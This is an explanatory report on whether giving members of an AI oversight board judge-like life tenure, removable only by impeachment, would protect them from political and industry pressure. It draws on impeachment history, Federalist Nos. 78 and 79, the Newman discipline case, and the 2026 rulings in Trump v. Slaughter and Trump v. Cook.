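# Life tenure for an AI oversight board: would removal only by impeachment protect it from political and company pressure?

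## The question, and how federal judges are protected

Federal judges in the United States have life tenure, which means they keep their posts until they die or resign, unless Congress removes them by impeachment. The House of Representatives accuses the judge by majority vote, and the Senate then holds a trial, where conviction requires a two-thirds vote. Life tenure exists so that judges can rule against a President, Congress or a wealthy litigant without losing their jobs.

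In 2026 the head of an AI company, a well-known law professor and White House officials all worked on plans for bodies that would check the most capable AI systems. An AI oversight board is a public or private body whose members examine these systems and report on them, set rules for them or block their release. Its members will have to make decisions that disappoint powerful people, including those at the companies that develop the systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This report asks whether making members removable only by impeachment, as federal judges are, would protect them from pressure by governments and these companies. The answer depends on the forms the pressure takes and on how much of a judge's independence comes from tenure alone.

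### What a board would do, and who would press it

Testing is the mildest job a board could have. Its staff examine a model before release to find out whether it would help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its examiners. More is at stake if the board publishes the results, because customers, investors and legislators can read them. A board that also writes rules decides what every AI company must do before it sells a model, and a board with the power to block a release can keep a company from earning money from that model.

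The companies' motive is plain enough. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the July 2026 essay in which the head of Google DeepMind set out a plan for oversight, describes his field as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. In a race a month's delay is expensive, and so is a public finding that a model helps hackers. A company may also want the board to be strict with somebody else. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the same rule costs different companies different amounts, so one of them will always gain from its enforcement. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.)

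The US government put pressure on Anthropic at least twice in 2026, as *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes. In late February, Anthropic refused contract terms that the Department of Defense wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to foreign entities, and a federal court blocked the designation. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which in practice meant switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

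The government had a real worry, since a model that finds security holes can help attackers. Wilf-Townsend objects that the orders were unilateral and opaque, and that they fell on one company when its rivals may have been in the same position. The article also discusses the opposite danger. If a handful of AI companies become national champions, with contracts and prestige at stake, an administration will be tempted to do them favours. So a board could hear from the White House one month that a model is too dangerous to release, and the next that the board's caution is losing the race with China. In July, after a strong Chinese model appeared, the presidential adviser David Sacks was already blaming America for "tying itself in knots", according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

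### What exists, and what people proposed in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Department of Commerce, already evaluates advanced AI models for safety and capabilities. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but most writing about it uses the old name. Its leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, and its findings inform decisions that other officials make. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, thinks it is right to separate measuring from deciding, and wants private testers to grow up around CAISI. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such arrangements.

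The post of CAISI's director has offered little security. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute has doubled as acting director since then. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its reports on models, and members of Congress began to ask about this in August. These details come from an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that three senior CAISI officials were to start reporting to two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber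 Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the President could bring more money. Both stories rely on unnamed officials for their accounts of the new reporting line.

Hassabis instead proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. AI companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling in the US market, and the body could if necessary coordinate a slowdown among the companies. Hassabis told Axios that most of its board members should be independent. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,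 preferred a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, which would have the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a plan close to Hassabis's, with the new regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By October the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force, and Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that its plan might let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation.

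In September the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for a public body, and *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) sketches a five-member commission that could investigate, demand reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. The campaign group ControlAI had a similar design in mind, in which the President would nominate commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and the two parties would have near parity.

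Nobody appears to have proposed life tenure for members of an AI oversight board. The longest proposed term is fourteen years, in a draft that Lumiere circulated in April. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) calls for seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, who would elect their own chair. Fees from AI companies would fund the commission instead of money from Congress. Lumiere chose fourteen-year terms to stop any single President from filling a majority of the seats. But if the terms were evenly staggered, one seat would open every two years, so a President who served eight years would still fill four of the seven, a majority.

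### Two settings inside the word "tenure"

Tenure combines the length of a member's service with the rules on who may end it early and on what grounds, and a statute can set these separately. A commissioner whom the President may dismiss at any time has no protection, even with a fourteen-year term. Someone who has a three-year term and cannot be dismissed is safe for three years, but may then worry about reappointment. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* treats independence as a bundle of features, including fixed terms and limits on removal, and examines how much political pressure each one absorbs.

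US law has three main standards for removing officials. Officials who serve at will can be dismissed for any reason or none. Officials removable only for cause can be dismissed only on grounds that a statute names, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Federal judges serve during good behaviour, which means that their post has no end date and they can lose it against their wishes only through impeachment.

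The proposals of 2026 combine the settings in different ways.

| Plan | Body | How long members serve | Who may remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumiere | Federal commission of seven | 14 years, staggered | Removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Thomas | Private board under a federal supervisor | More than 4 years, staggered | The board alone |
| Sunstein | Federal commission of five | Not specified | The President, who might publicly promise to act only for cause |
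| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | Not specified | Not specified |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a small independent body with a narrower subject than the other designs. It would read AI companies' answers about who controls their systems and judge whether those answers hold up. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them. Terms vary fairly widely across this design and those in the table, and the shortest comes with one of the strongest protections against dismissal.

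In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law. Sunstein therefore thinks it unlikely that Congress could still give an AI commission enforceable protection, and offers the public promise as second best. Lumiere wrote before the ruling and conceded that, if the Court went that far, the draft's protections would need a constitutional amendment. Thomas instead places the protected people on a private board, outside the President's control.

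A commissioner's legal term can also be longer than the time they actually serve. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) found that members of federal commissions other than the chair stayed an average of 6.0 years in the 1980s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Scholars call the protection in the law formal independence, and the freedom that office holders have in practice actual independence. Freedman calls the old tenure protections "real on paper only", because commissioners faced penalties for defying a President and could expect rewards for falling into line. This is an assertion, and Freedman has an alternative to promote, but the falling averages at least show that a long legal term doesn't keep people in their seats.

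### The judges' protection, part by part

Article III judges are federal judges who hold office under the third article of the US Constitution. There are about 800, according to Garnett and Strauss's *Article III, Section One*, and they are protected in several ways.

The President nominates federal judges, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. This process is openly political, but once confirmed, a judge never again needs the approval of the President or the Senate to keep the post.

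The judge then serves "during good Behaviour". Americans have long taken this to mean that only impeachment and conviction can remove a judge, and in more than two centuries the Senate has convicted eight. The Constitution also says that a judge's pay "shall not be diminished" while the judge remains in office, so Congress and the President cannot punish a ruling with a pay cut. But this clause covers only the judge's own salary, and does not oblige Congress to pay for clerks, buildings or the court's other needs. That gap would be much wider for an AI oversight board, because Hassabis expects testing to need expensive specialists and large amounts of computing power. Without money for these, members could examine very little, even with guaranteed salaries.

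Jackson (2008), in *Packages of judicial independence*, argues that rules on selection, tenure and removal work as a package, together with habits and political culture, and that changing one element may require changing others. If that is right, a legislature that copied only the ban on removal would be copying only part of the package.

Many people who judge cases for the federal government do not have life tenure. Garnett and Strauss point to the thousands of agency officials who decide matters such as whether an advertisement deceives or whether somebody should receive disability benefits. Most serve for only a few years. The courts accept this because the losing party can generally appeal to a judge who does have life tenure. Critics of life tenure, whom Garnett and Strauss also describe, would give even those judges a single term of 14 or 18 years. Nobody could fire them during the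 term, and they would have no reason to seek favor in the hope of a second one.

### From the Act of Settlement to Hamilton

Before the eighteenth century, many people in England, including the Crown, regarded the king's courts as part of his government. The Heritage Foundation's *Good Behavior Clause* recounts that the Act of Settlement of 1701 made life tenure the rule for judges, although it took full effect only in 1760. The Crown and Parliament could still remove a judge by acting together, and a court could annul a judge's appointment for misbehaviour. Judges in the American colonies did not have the same protection, and the Declaration of Independence lists among its grievances that the king had made judges dependent on his will for their tenure.

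At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, John Dickinson moved to let the executive remove judges at the request of both houses of Congress, much as in England. Gouverneur Morris objected that it was contradictory to let judges serve during good behaviour and yet remove them without a trial. The motion lost by seven votes to one. Two weeks later the delegates extended impeachment, which they had just settled on for the President, to all civil officers. This made American judges harder to remove than English judges, whose tenure had inspired the rule.

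The fullest defence of life tenure for judges came from Hamilton in *Federalist No. 78*, one of a series of essays urging ratification of the Constitution. Hamilton argued that a judge who needs reappointment will try to please whoever controls it. If that is the President or Congress, the judge will try to please that branch, and if both have a say, the judge will hesitate to offend either. If the voters choose, the judge will court popularity. Periodic appointment, "however regulated, or by whomsoever made", would therefore, in Hamilton's view, destroy the independence a judge needs to strike down an unconstitutional law. The same reasoning applies to an AI oversight board, whose reappointments AI companies might also control.

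Hamilton also argued that law takes long study, that few people master it and fewer still are honest as well, and that such people will not give up a lucrative practice for a temporary seat. The few who can test frontier models also have lucrative alternatives, and Thomas puts the price of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. But legal knowledge accumulates through precedent and rewards a long career, while Hassabis expects tests of AI models to need updating perhaps every quarter.

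In *The Federalist Papers, No. 79*, Hamilton puts permanent office first but argues that judges also need fixed pay, because "a power over a man’s subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

Hamilton thought it safe to make judges so independent because courts are weak. The President holds the sword and Congress the purse, while the judiciary has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment", and relies on the executive even to carry out its rulings. Some of Hamilton's contemporaries doubted that a court able to strike down laws was weak, and the argument continues today. His reasoning would fit a board that only tested models and published results, perhaps better than it fits the Supreme Court, but not a board that wrote the rules and then blocked releases under them. Courts block things too, as Hegseth found, but a judge waits for somebody to bring a case and then applies law that others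 made. The more a board can do on its own initiative, the less Hamilton's reason for trusting it with permanent office applies.

### How pressure can reach a member

Removal is only one of the ways in which pressure can reach the member of a board:

- Removal: a President, a minister or a company's directors dismiss the member, or let it be known that they might.
- Appointment: whoever fills the seats picks people who already agree, or leaves seats empty.
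- Budget: whoever pays for the board cuts its money for staff and computing, even if members' salaries are safe.
- Abolition: a legislature closes the whole body. Thomas Jefferson's allies in Congress did this to a set of federal courts in 1802, and the judges' life tenure did not save their seats.
- Future jobs: a member hopes to work later for a company under review, or has just come from one. Movement of this kind between a regulator and an industry goes by the name of the revolving door.
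- Access to information: the company decides what the board may see. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that AI companies now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.
- Persuasion: the people who understand the models best mostly work for the companies, and a member who depends on their explanations may come to share their view of what is reasonable. When an overseer ends up serving the interests of those it oversees, scholars speak of capture, and it can happen without a threat or a bribe.

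## How impeachment works as the only way to remove a member

A President who wants to remove a federal judge has to persuade Congress to do it. The process normally begins in the House Judiciary Committee, which decides whether to act on a House member's resolution. If the committee investigates and finds sufficient grounds, it drafts charges, called articles of impeachment, which the full House can approve by simple majority. If the House approves them, the judge stays in office while the Senate prepares a trial.

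According to the Federal Bar Association's *When Federal Judges Are Impeached*, the vice president, not the Chief Justice, presides over a judge's trial. If two-thirds of the senators vote to convict on any one article, the judge loses the post automatically, under a practice dating from 1936. The Senate may then vote separately to bar the person from future federal office. A convicted judge cannot appeal, because the Supreme Court held in 1993, in a case brought by the removed judge Walter Nixon, that courts may not review how the Senate conducts these trials.

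The Constitution allows Congress to remove the President, the vice president and "all civil Officers of the United States" for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". It doesn't define the last phrase. Lawyers have long counted judges as civil officers, and members of a federal AI commission would presumably count too. Members of a private board, such as the industry-funded body that Hassabis proposed, hold no federal office, so Congress could not impeach them. For them, "removable only by impeachment" would have to mean a similar procedure in which another body took the Senate's role.

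### The judges whom Congress removed

The House has impeached fifteen federal judges since 1789. The Senate convicted eight and acquitted four, and three resigned before the Senate reached a verdict. The list in the Federal Judicial Center's *Impeachments of Federal Judges* gives the charges and dates for each of them. These are the eight who lost their posts:

| Judge | Removed | Charges | From impeachment to removal |
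|---|---|---|---|
| John Pickering | 1804 | Mental instability, intoxication on the bench | 12 months |
| West Humphreys | 1862 | Refusing to hold court, waging war against the United States | 7 weeks |
| Robert Archbald | 1913 | Improper business relationship with litigants | 6 months |
| Halsted Ritter | 1936 | Favouritism in appointing bankruptcy receivers, practising law while a judge | 7 weeks |
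| Harry Claiborne | 1986 | Tax evasion, staying on the bench after a criminal conviction | 11 weeks |
| Alcee Hastings | 1989 | Perjury, conspiring to solicit a bribe | 14 months |
| Walter Nixon | 1989 | Perjury before a grand jury | 6 months |
| Thomas Porteous | 2010 | Taking bribes, false statements under penalty of perjury | 9 months |

Most of this conduct was criminal or close to it, although the Senate doesn't need a criminal conviction. Congress removed Hastings after a jury had acquitted him. Only Pickering's case resembles removal for inability to do the job, and it is more than two hundred years old. Nothing on the list resembles the "inefficiency" for which a commissioner with ordinary for-cause protection can be dismissed.

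Even the quickest removal, Ritter's, took 46 days from the House's vote, longer than the 30 days Hassabis would give testers to examine a new model before release. A member of an AI oversight board who was selling favourable reports could sign several more before the Senate voted.

### Samuel Chase, and impeachment for rulings

In 1804 a House controlled by Thomas Jefferson's party impeached Samuel Chase, a Supreme Court justice appointed by George Washington and a member of the rival Federalists. According to the Heritage Foundation, the charges were bias in two criminal trials, a "political harangue" to a grand jury, and the use of a bench warrant where a summons would have done. Chase's lawyers asked whether the Senate meant to "fix a standard of politeness in a judge". Jefferson's party held 25 seats in the Senate, more than enough to convict, but the Senate acquitted Chase on every charge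 in 1805, so some of the party's senators must have voted to acquit. Jefferson complained that impeachment was "a bungling way" of removing judges.

Two centuries later Chief Justice William Rehnquist described Chase's acquittal as a "political precedent" that Congress may not impeach judges for their judicial acts. It is political in that no court enforces it. Senators follow it because earlier senators did, and perhaps because each party expects its own judges to need it one day. The later record is consistent with the precedent. *Impeachment* (Luther, 2026), an exhibit for a Senate hearing, sorts the fifteen cases by offence and puts four under abuse of official power. The Senate acquitted three of those judges, including Chase, and the fourth resigned.

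An AI oversight board would start with no such precedent. The first time the House impeached a member for blocking a release, senators would have to decide whether the block deserved the same respect as a judge's ruling. Defenders of judges can point out that litigants can appeal rulings they think are wrong. An AI company could probably challenge a blocked release in court too, but it is less clear who would hear an appeal against a test result that the board had published and customers had already read.

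### The campaign of 2025 and 2026

The Chase precedent recently faced its hardest test in a long time. President Trump and his allies called for the removal of judges who had ruled against his agenda. Representative Brandon Gill filed articles of impeachment against James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, after Boasberg ruled against the administration's use of the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, to deport people.

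Senator Ted Cruz then organised a hearing titled "Impeachment: Holding Rogue Judges Accountable", which targeted Boasberg and Deborah Boardman, a trial judge in Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Scorned by GOP Refuse to Appear at Hearing on Impeachment* (2025) reported that both declined to testify. The hearing took place on 7 January 2026 after two postponements. Nate Raymond of Reuters reported that Cruz argued Congress can remove judges for subtler abuses that may break no criminal law. Cruz has some precedent for this, since Pickering's drunkenness was not a crime. But neither Pickering nor any other judge on the list was removed over the content of a ruling.

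Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that the remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal, as Chief Justice John Roberts had also said. Whitehouse also said the hearing looked like an attempt to intimidate judges. The same day, Cruz wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson asking the House to impeach both judges. Whitehouse responded with his own letter to Johnson, disputing Cruz's facts about Boasberg.

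In August, Representative Andy Ogles also announced articles of impeachment against Allison Burroughs, a judge in Massachusetts who had temporarily stopped the government from ending the protected status of about 1,100 Somali nationals, according to McCue (2026), in *Activist’ Judge Who Attempted To Overrule The Supreme Court Judge Faces Impeachment*. In a June resolution, two Georgia Republicans sought to impeach Eleanor Ross, an Atlanta judge, over conduct unrelated to her rulings, according to Brumback (2026), in *Impeachment sought against federal judge over alleged sex in chambers*. An investigation had found that Ross had sex with a police officer in her chambers, attended a partisan event and lied to the investigators. Her case is much closer to the ones in which the Senate has convicted.

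The campaign to impeach judges over their rulings has not removed anyone, and the Federal Judicial Center's list of impeached judges still ends with Porteous in 2010. The sponsors never had the votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats at the time of the hearing, so conviction would have needed at least 14 senators from outside the party.

### Thirty-four senators

The Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the senators present to convict. If all 100 are present, conviction takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can keep a judge in office. If ten are absent, conviction takes 60 votes, and 31 senators can block it.

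Suppose Congress gave the same protection to an AI oversight board. One member has failed a company's model on good evidence, and the company's allies in the House want revenge. Another member has been quietly passing that company's models in return for a promised job. The House impeaches both. Each keeps the seat if 34 senators vote to acquit, and those senators need not say whether they studied the evidence or voted out of loyalty to a party or gratitude to a donor. The same threshold would protect a third member who is honest but no longer understands the systems under test. This member is probably even safer, because incompetence is hard to describe as a high crime.

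Both parties have more than 34 senators, so either can block a conviction alone. A member whom one party regarded as its own would be almost impossible to remove, whatever the member had done. This protects members well against a hostile President, whose party would need many votes from its opponents to convict. It protects a member captured by the companies equally well, provided that the companies have enough allies in one party.

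In the 1780s, an opponent of the Constitution writing as Brutus warned that Congress would be unable to remove judges for incapacity or errors of judgement, and that judges would be independent of "every power under heaven". Hamilton answered that any other way of removing them would be open to abuse. Most Americans have accepted this trade-off for judges. The harm from a bad member is likely to be greater on an AI oversight board, because a bad judge's rulings can usually be appealed to a higher court, while an AI model that a captured member has approved is already in use.

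### One in five hundred, and the judges who left first

*Why Judges Resign* (Van Tassel, Wirtz and Wonders, 1993), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, counted 2,627 people who served as federal judges between 1789 and 1992. Congress had removed seven of them by then, which is 0.27 per cent, or one in 375. Hall Approved's *Article III Federal Judges*, a private directory, gives a more recent total of 4,055. With Porteous, eight judges have been removed, which is 0.20 per cent of that total, or about one in 507. The two totals may not treat every kind of appointment alike, but this hardly affects the result. At the lower rate, a board of seven would change its entire membership about seventy times before it could expect to lose one member to impeachment.

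The figure is a poor measure of how many judges deserved to go, and it leaves out those who resigned under threat. Van Tassel and colleagues found that 184 judges had resigned for stated reasons other than age or health, and they devoted a chapter to resignations that followed allegations of misbehaviour. They also described five sitting judges whom the Justice Department had prosecuted in the 1980s and early 1990s. None resigned when charged or convicted. Claiborne drew his salary through two years in prison and vowed to return to the bench. Robert Collins, in prison from 1991, was still collecting $133,600 a year when the study came out. Congress removed three of the five. Collins and the remaining judge, Robert Aguilar, eventually resigned, so neither is among the fifteen.

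Two more recent cases are missing for the same reason. The Judicial Conference, the judiciary's governing body, can tell the House that it sees grounds for impeachment. Its *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026) notes that Congress did not act on the last two of these notices. The judges concerned, Mark Fuller of Alabama and Joshua Kindred of Alaska, had already resigned when the notices reached Congress.

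The threat of impeachment, usually alongside a criminal case or disciplinary inquiry, leads some judges to leave office without a trial in Congress. It works best on people with something to hide or a reputation to lose. An AI expert with good job offers elsewhere might leave a board more readily than a judge would leave the bench, and over much weaker accusations.

### Could a court remove a judge instead?

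Prakash and Smith (2006), in *How To Remove a Federal Judge*, disputed the usual view that federal judges can be removed only by impeachment. They noted that the Constitution puts "good Behaviour" and impeachment in different articles and doesn't connect them. They also argued that in England and the colonies, people could grant almost anything during good behaviour, including land, a licence or a job. A grantor who wanted it back had to prove misbehaviour in an ordinary court, with witnesses and evidence. Impeachment was a criminal proceeding in the legislature and was largely unrelated. Many early state constitutions also treated the two separately.

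Prakash and Smith concluded that Congress could pass a law allowing courts to remove judges for misbehaviour, including conduct less serious than high crimes. They also answered the argument that impeachment must be the only route because the Constitution mentions no other. That reading would give every postmaster life tenure, they argued, and the First Congress rejected it in 1789.

In a published response, the law professor Martin Redish argues that the words about good behaviour simply refer the reader to impeachment. Hamilton supports this reading in *Federalist No. 79*, where he calls impeachment "the only provision on the point" that is consistent with judicial independence. Supreme Court opinions have used similar language. The historical evidence for Prakash and Smith's view is also weakest for high-ranking judges, the cases that matter most to their argument. Raoul Berger, who also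 believed that courts could remove judges, admitted that English courts had used the procedure against lesser officials and that there was no case in which one had removed a judge of comparable rank.

Prakash and Smith make a strong case about what "good behaviour" once meant, but a weaker one for applying that meaning to senior judges. Congress has never tried their idea, and the disciplinary law it passed in 1980 forbids the courts to remove a life-tenured judge. If an AI oversight board followed the older practice, anyone seeking to remove a member would have to prove misbehaviour to a court, and the court would decide the matter rather than the President or 34 senators.

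### Discipline without removal: Judge Newman

Judges can restrict a colleague's work without removing them. In 1965 the judges who supervised the Tenth Circuit, a regional group of federal courts, barred Stephen Chandler, a trial judge in Oklahoma, from acting in any case. The order did not last, and the Supreme Court dismissed Chandler's challenge without deciding whether it had been lawful. Two justices dissented, arguing that no group of federal judges may strip another of the power to judge.

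The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 created a formal procedure for disciplining federal judges, which Judge Garcia describes in *Newman v. Moore* (2025). Anyone may file a complaint, and the chief judge of a circuit may also start one. The chief judge either closes the matter or sends it to a special committee, usually the chief judge and two colleagues, which can issue subpoenas. The committee reports to the circuit's judicial council. The council may censure the judge, ask the judge to retire, or stop assigning new cases "on a temporary basis for a time certain", but it may not remove the judge. A judge who objects can petition the Judicial Conference, but the Act bars most challenges in the ordinary courts.

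In March 2023 Kimberly Moore, chief judge of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, started a complaint against Pauline Newman, a 95-year-old judge on the same court. Court staff had reported signs of mental decline. A committee of judges that included Moore asked for medical records and neurological tests. Newman refused and asked for judges from another circuit to take over, arguing that her accusers and witnesses were also deciding the case. The court's judicial council treated the refusal itself as misconduct and suspended her from new cases for a year in September 2023. It renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025. A neurosurgeon Newman consulted found her fit to serve, but three experts the committee hired disagreed.

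Newman argues that barring a judge from hearing cases effectively removes her from office, which only impeachment can do. In March 2026 a committee of the Judicial Conference rejected the argument, reasoning that judicial power belongs to the courts as a whole rather than to each judge, and that a suspension is temporary as long as new evidence could end it. The D.C. Circuit had ruled in 2025 that it could not review most of her claims, but said she had raised "important and serious questions", as IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman’s Appeal While Hinting at Constitutional Problems* (2025) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026.

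Newman eventually got the outside judges she wanted. Fix the Court's *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024), the advocacy group's running list, records that Roberts moved the complaint to the Eleventh Circuit's judicial council in August 2026. The public learned of the transfer on 6 October, when Newman was 99 and had gone three years without new cases. Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* describes lawyers' worries that the new proceeding will not be transparent. In September a House Republican had introduced a bill to reform the system, citing "major flaws" that the case had exposed.

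Whether Newman is fit to judge remains undecided, and the case is a problem for life tenure either way. Either her colleagues have kept a fit judge from her work for three years without a vote in Congress, or three years have not been enough to establish that she is unfit. A board would also have to choose between letting members suspend one another, which would give a majority a way to silence a dissenter, and letting an impaired member keep voting. The federal courts can send a dispute to judges in another circuit, but the founders of a single board of five or seven members would have to name an outside body in advance to hear such cases.

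## Whether US law would allow a life-tenured AI board

The Constitution itself protects judges from dismissal. Other federal officials are protected only if Congress passes a law protecting them, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot do this for the people who run a regulatory agency. Congress could still give some kinds of AI oversight board something close to a judge's tenure, but these are mostly boards with little power over AI companies.

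### A postmaster and a trade commissioner

In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Supreme Court ruled for the President in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, reasoned that a President cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must work through other people and be able to dismiss those he can no longer answer for.

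Nine years later the Court made a large exception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and by law the President could remove its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, without alleging any of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously that the dismissal was unlawful. They described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that it exercised no part of the executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

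Humphrey was a weak example of why regulators should be protected from removal. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch portrays him as a failed Senate candidate who got the job through party loyalty, and perhaps through close ties to a timber industry that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. The rule the Court enforced for Humphrey would have protected a commissioner captured by industry just as well.

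### What the Court decided in June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, then ruled for Trump six to three, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

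Chief Justice John Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. Officials who use part of that power use it on the President's behalf, so voters can hold the President responsible only if the President can get rid of them. Roberts then went through the FTC's work and found three kinds of executive power:

- writing rules that have the force of law;
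- investigating companies and deciding cases against them inside the agency, with penalties that can bite before a court has heard the matter;
- suing companies in the name of the United States, and choosing what remedy to ask for.

Nothing in the opinion suggests that an agency needs all three. Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He also rejected what had been the usual defence of independent agencies, that a power can be partly executive.

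Several questions remain open. An agency that exercises no executive power may still have protected members, and Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". On this point Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". He set aside the Federal Reserve and specialised courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court. He also left unsettled the position of ordinary civil servants and of inferior officers, who hold significant authority but work under an agency head's supervision. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the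 Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that similar protections at other agencies now have a weak legal basis.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that Congress and the Presidents had settled the question themselves, starting with the railway commission of 1887, and that no clause of the Constitution gives the President an unlimited power of dismissal. Presidents already influenced these agencies by naming the chair and shaping the budget. She also warned that an agency's other safeguards depend on its members' protection from removal. Without it, a President can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a fixed term on any day. The FTC was down to two commissioners when she wrote. Lumiere's proposed AI commission relies on both party balance and fixed terms, and a President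 could now quickly undo them.

Roberts answered that agencies shielded from the President tend to fall under the influence of Congress, so they were never independent of politics. Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that the President would now control the power Congress had given these agencies, including the power to judge disputes in-house. A company that the President dislikes might fend off one agency and then face others that also answer to the President. Gorsuch wants the Court to respond by limiting how much lawmaking Congress may delegate. If other justices agree, an AI statute that simply told a board to keep models safe would face a second challenge, regardless of who could fire the board.

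### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, saying she had claimed two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve. Five days after the accusation appeared online, Trump sent a letter firing her. No President had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years. A trial judge ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court refused to lift the order.

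Roberts based the exception on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and put it under directors who answered to private shareholders. The President chose only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, founded in 1816. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political control would destroy such a bank's credit. Roberts reasoned that because the generation that wrote the Constitution accepted independent national banks, Article II must allow for their successor, the Federal Reserve. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the early banks had no power over anyone else, while the Federal Reserve regulates the banking industry and can fine banks a million dollars a day. An article in Lawfare calls the exception historically shaky but strong on practical grounds.

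The exception is probably safer than the five-to-four vote suggests. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that only Thomas thought the governors' protection unconstitutional. Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett objected partly because the Court decided so much at an early stage of the lawsuit.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the President must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing her. The hearing can be very modest. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, all of which could be handled in writing. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet this requirement. Trump may try again to remove her by following these steps, and Cook may then go back to court.

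The Court said less about what "cause" means. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility for the post counted. Roberts rejected both positions. The threshold is "substantial", and it depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A judge should ask whether the accusation shows unfitness or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement. It is still undecided whether a false statement on a mortgage form, made before the governor took office, would be enough.

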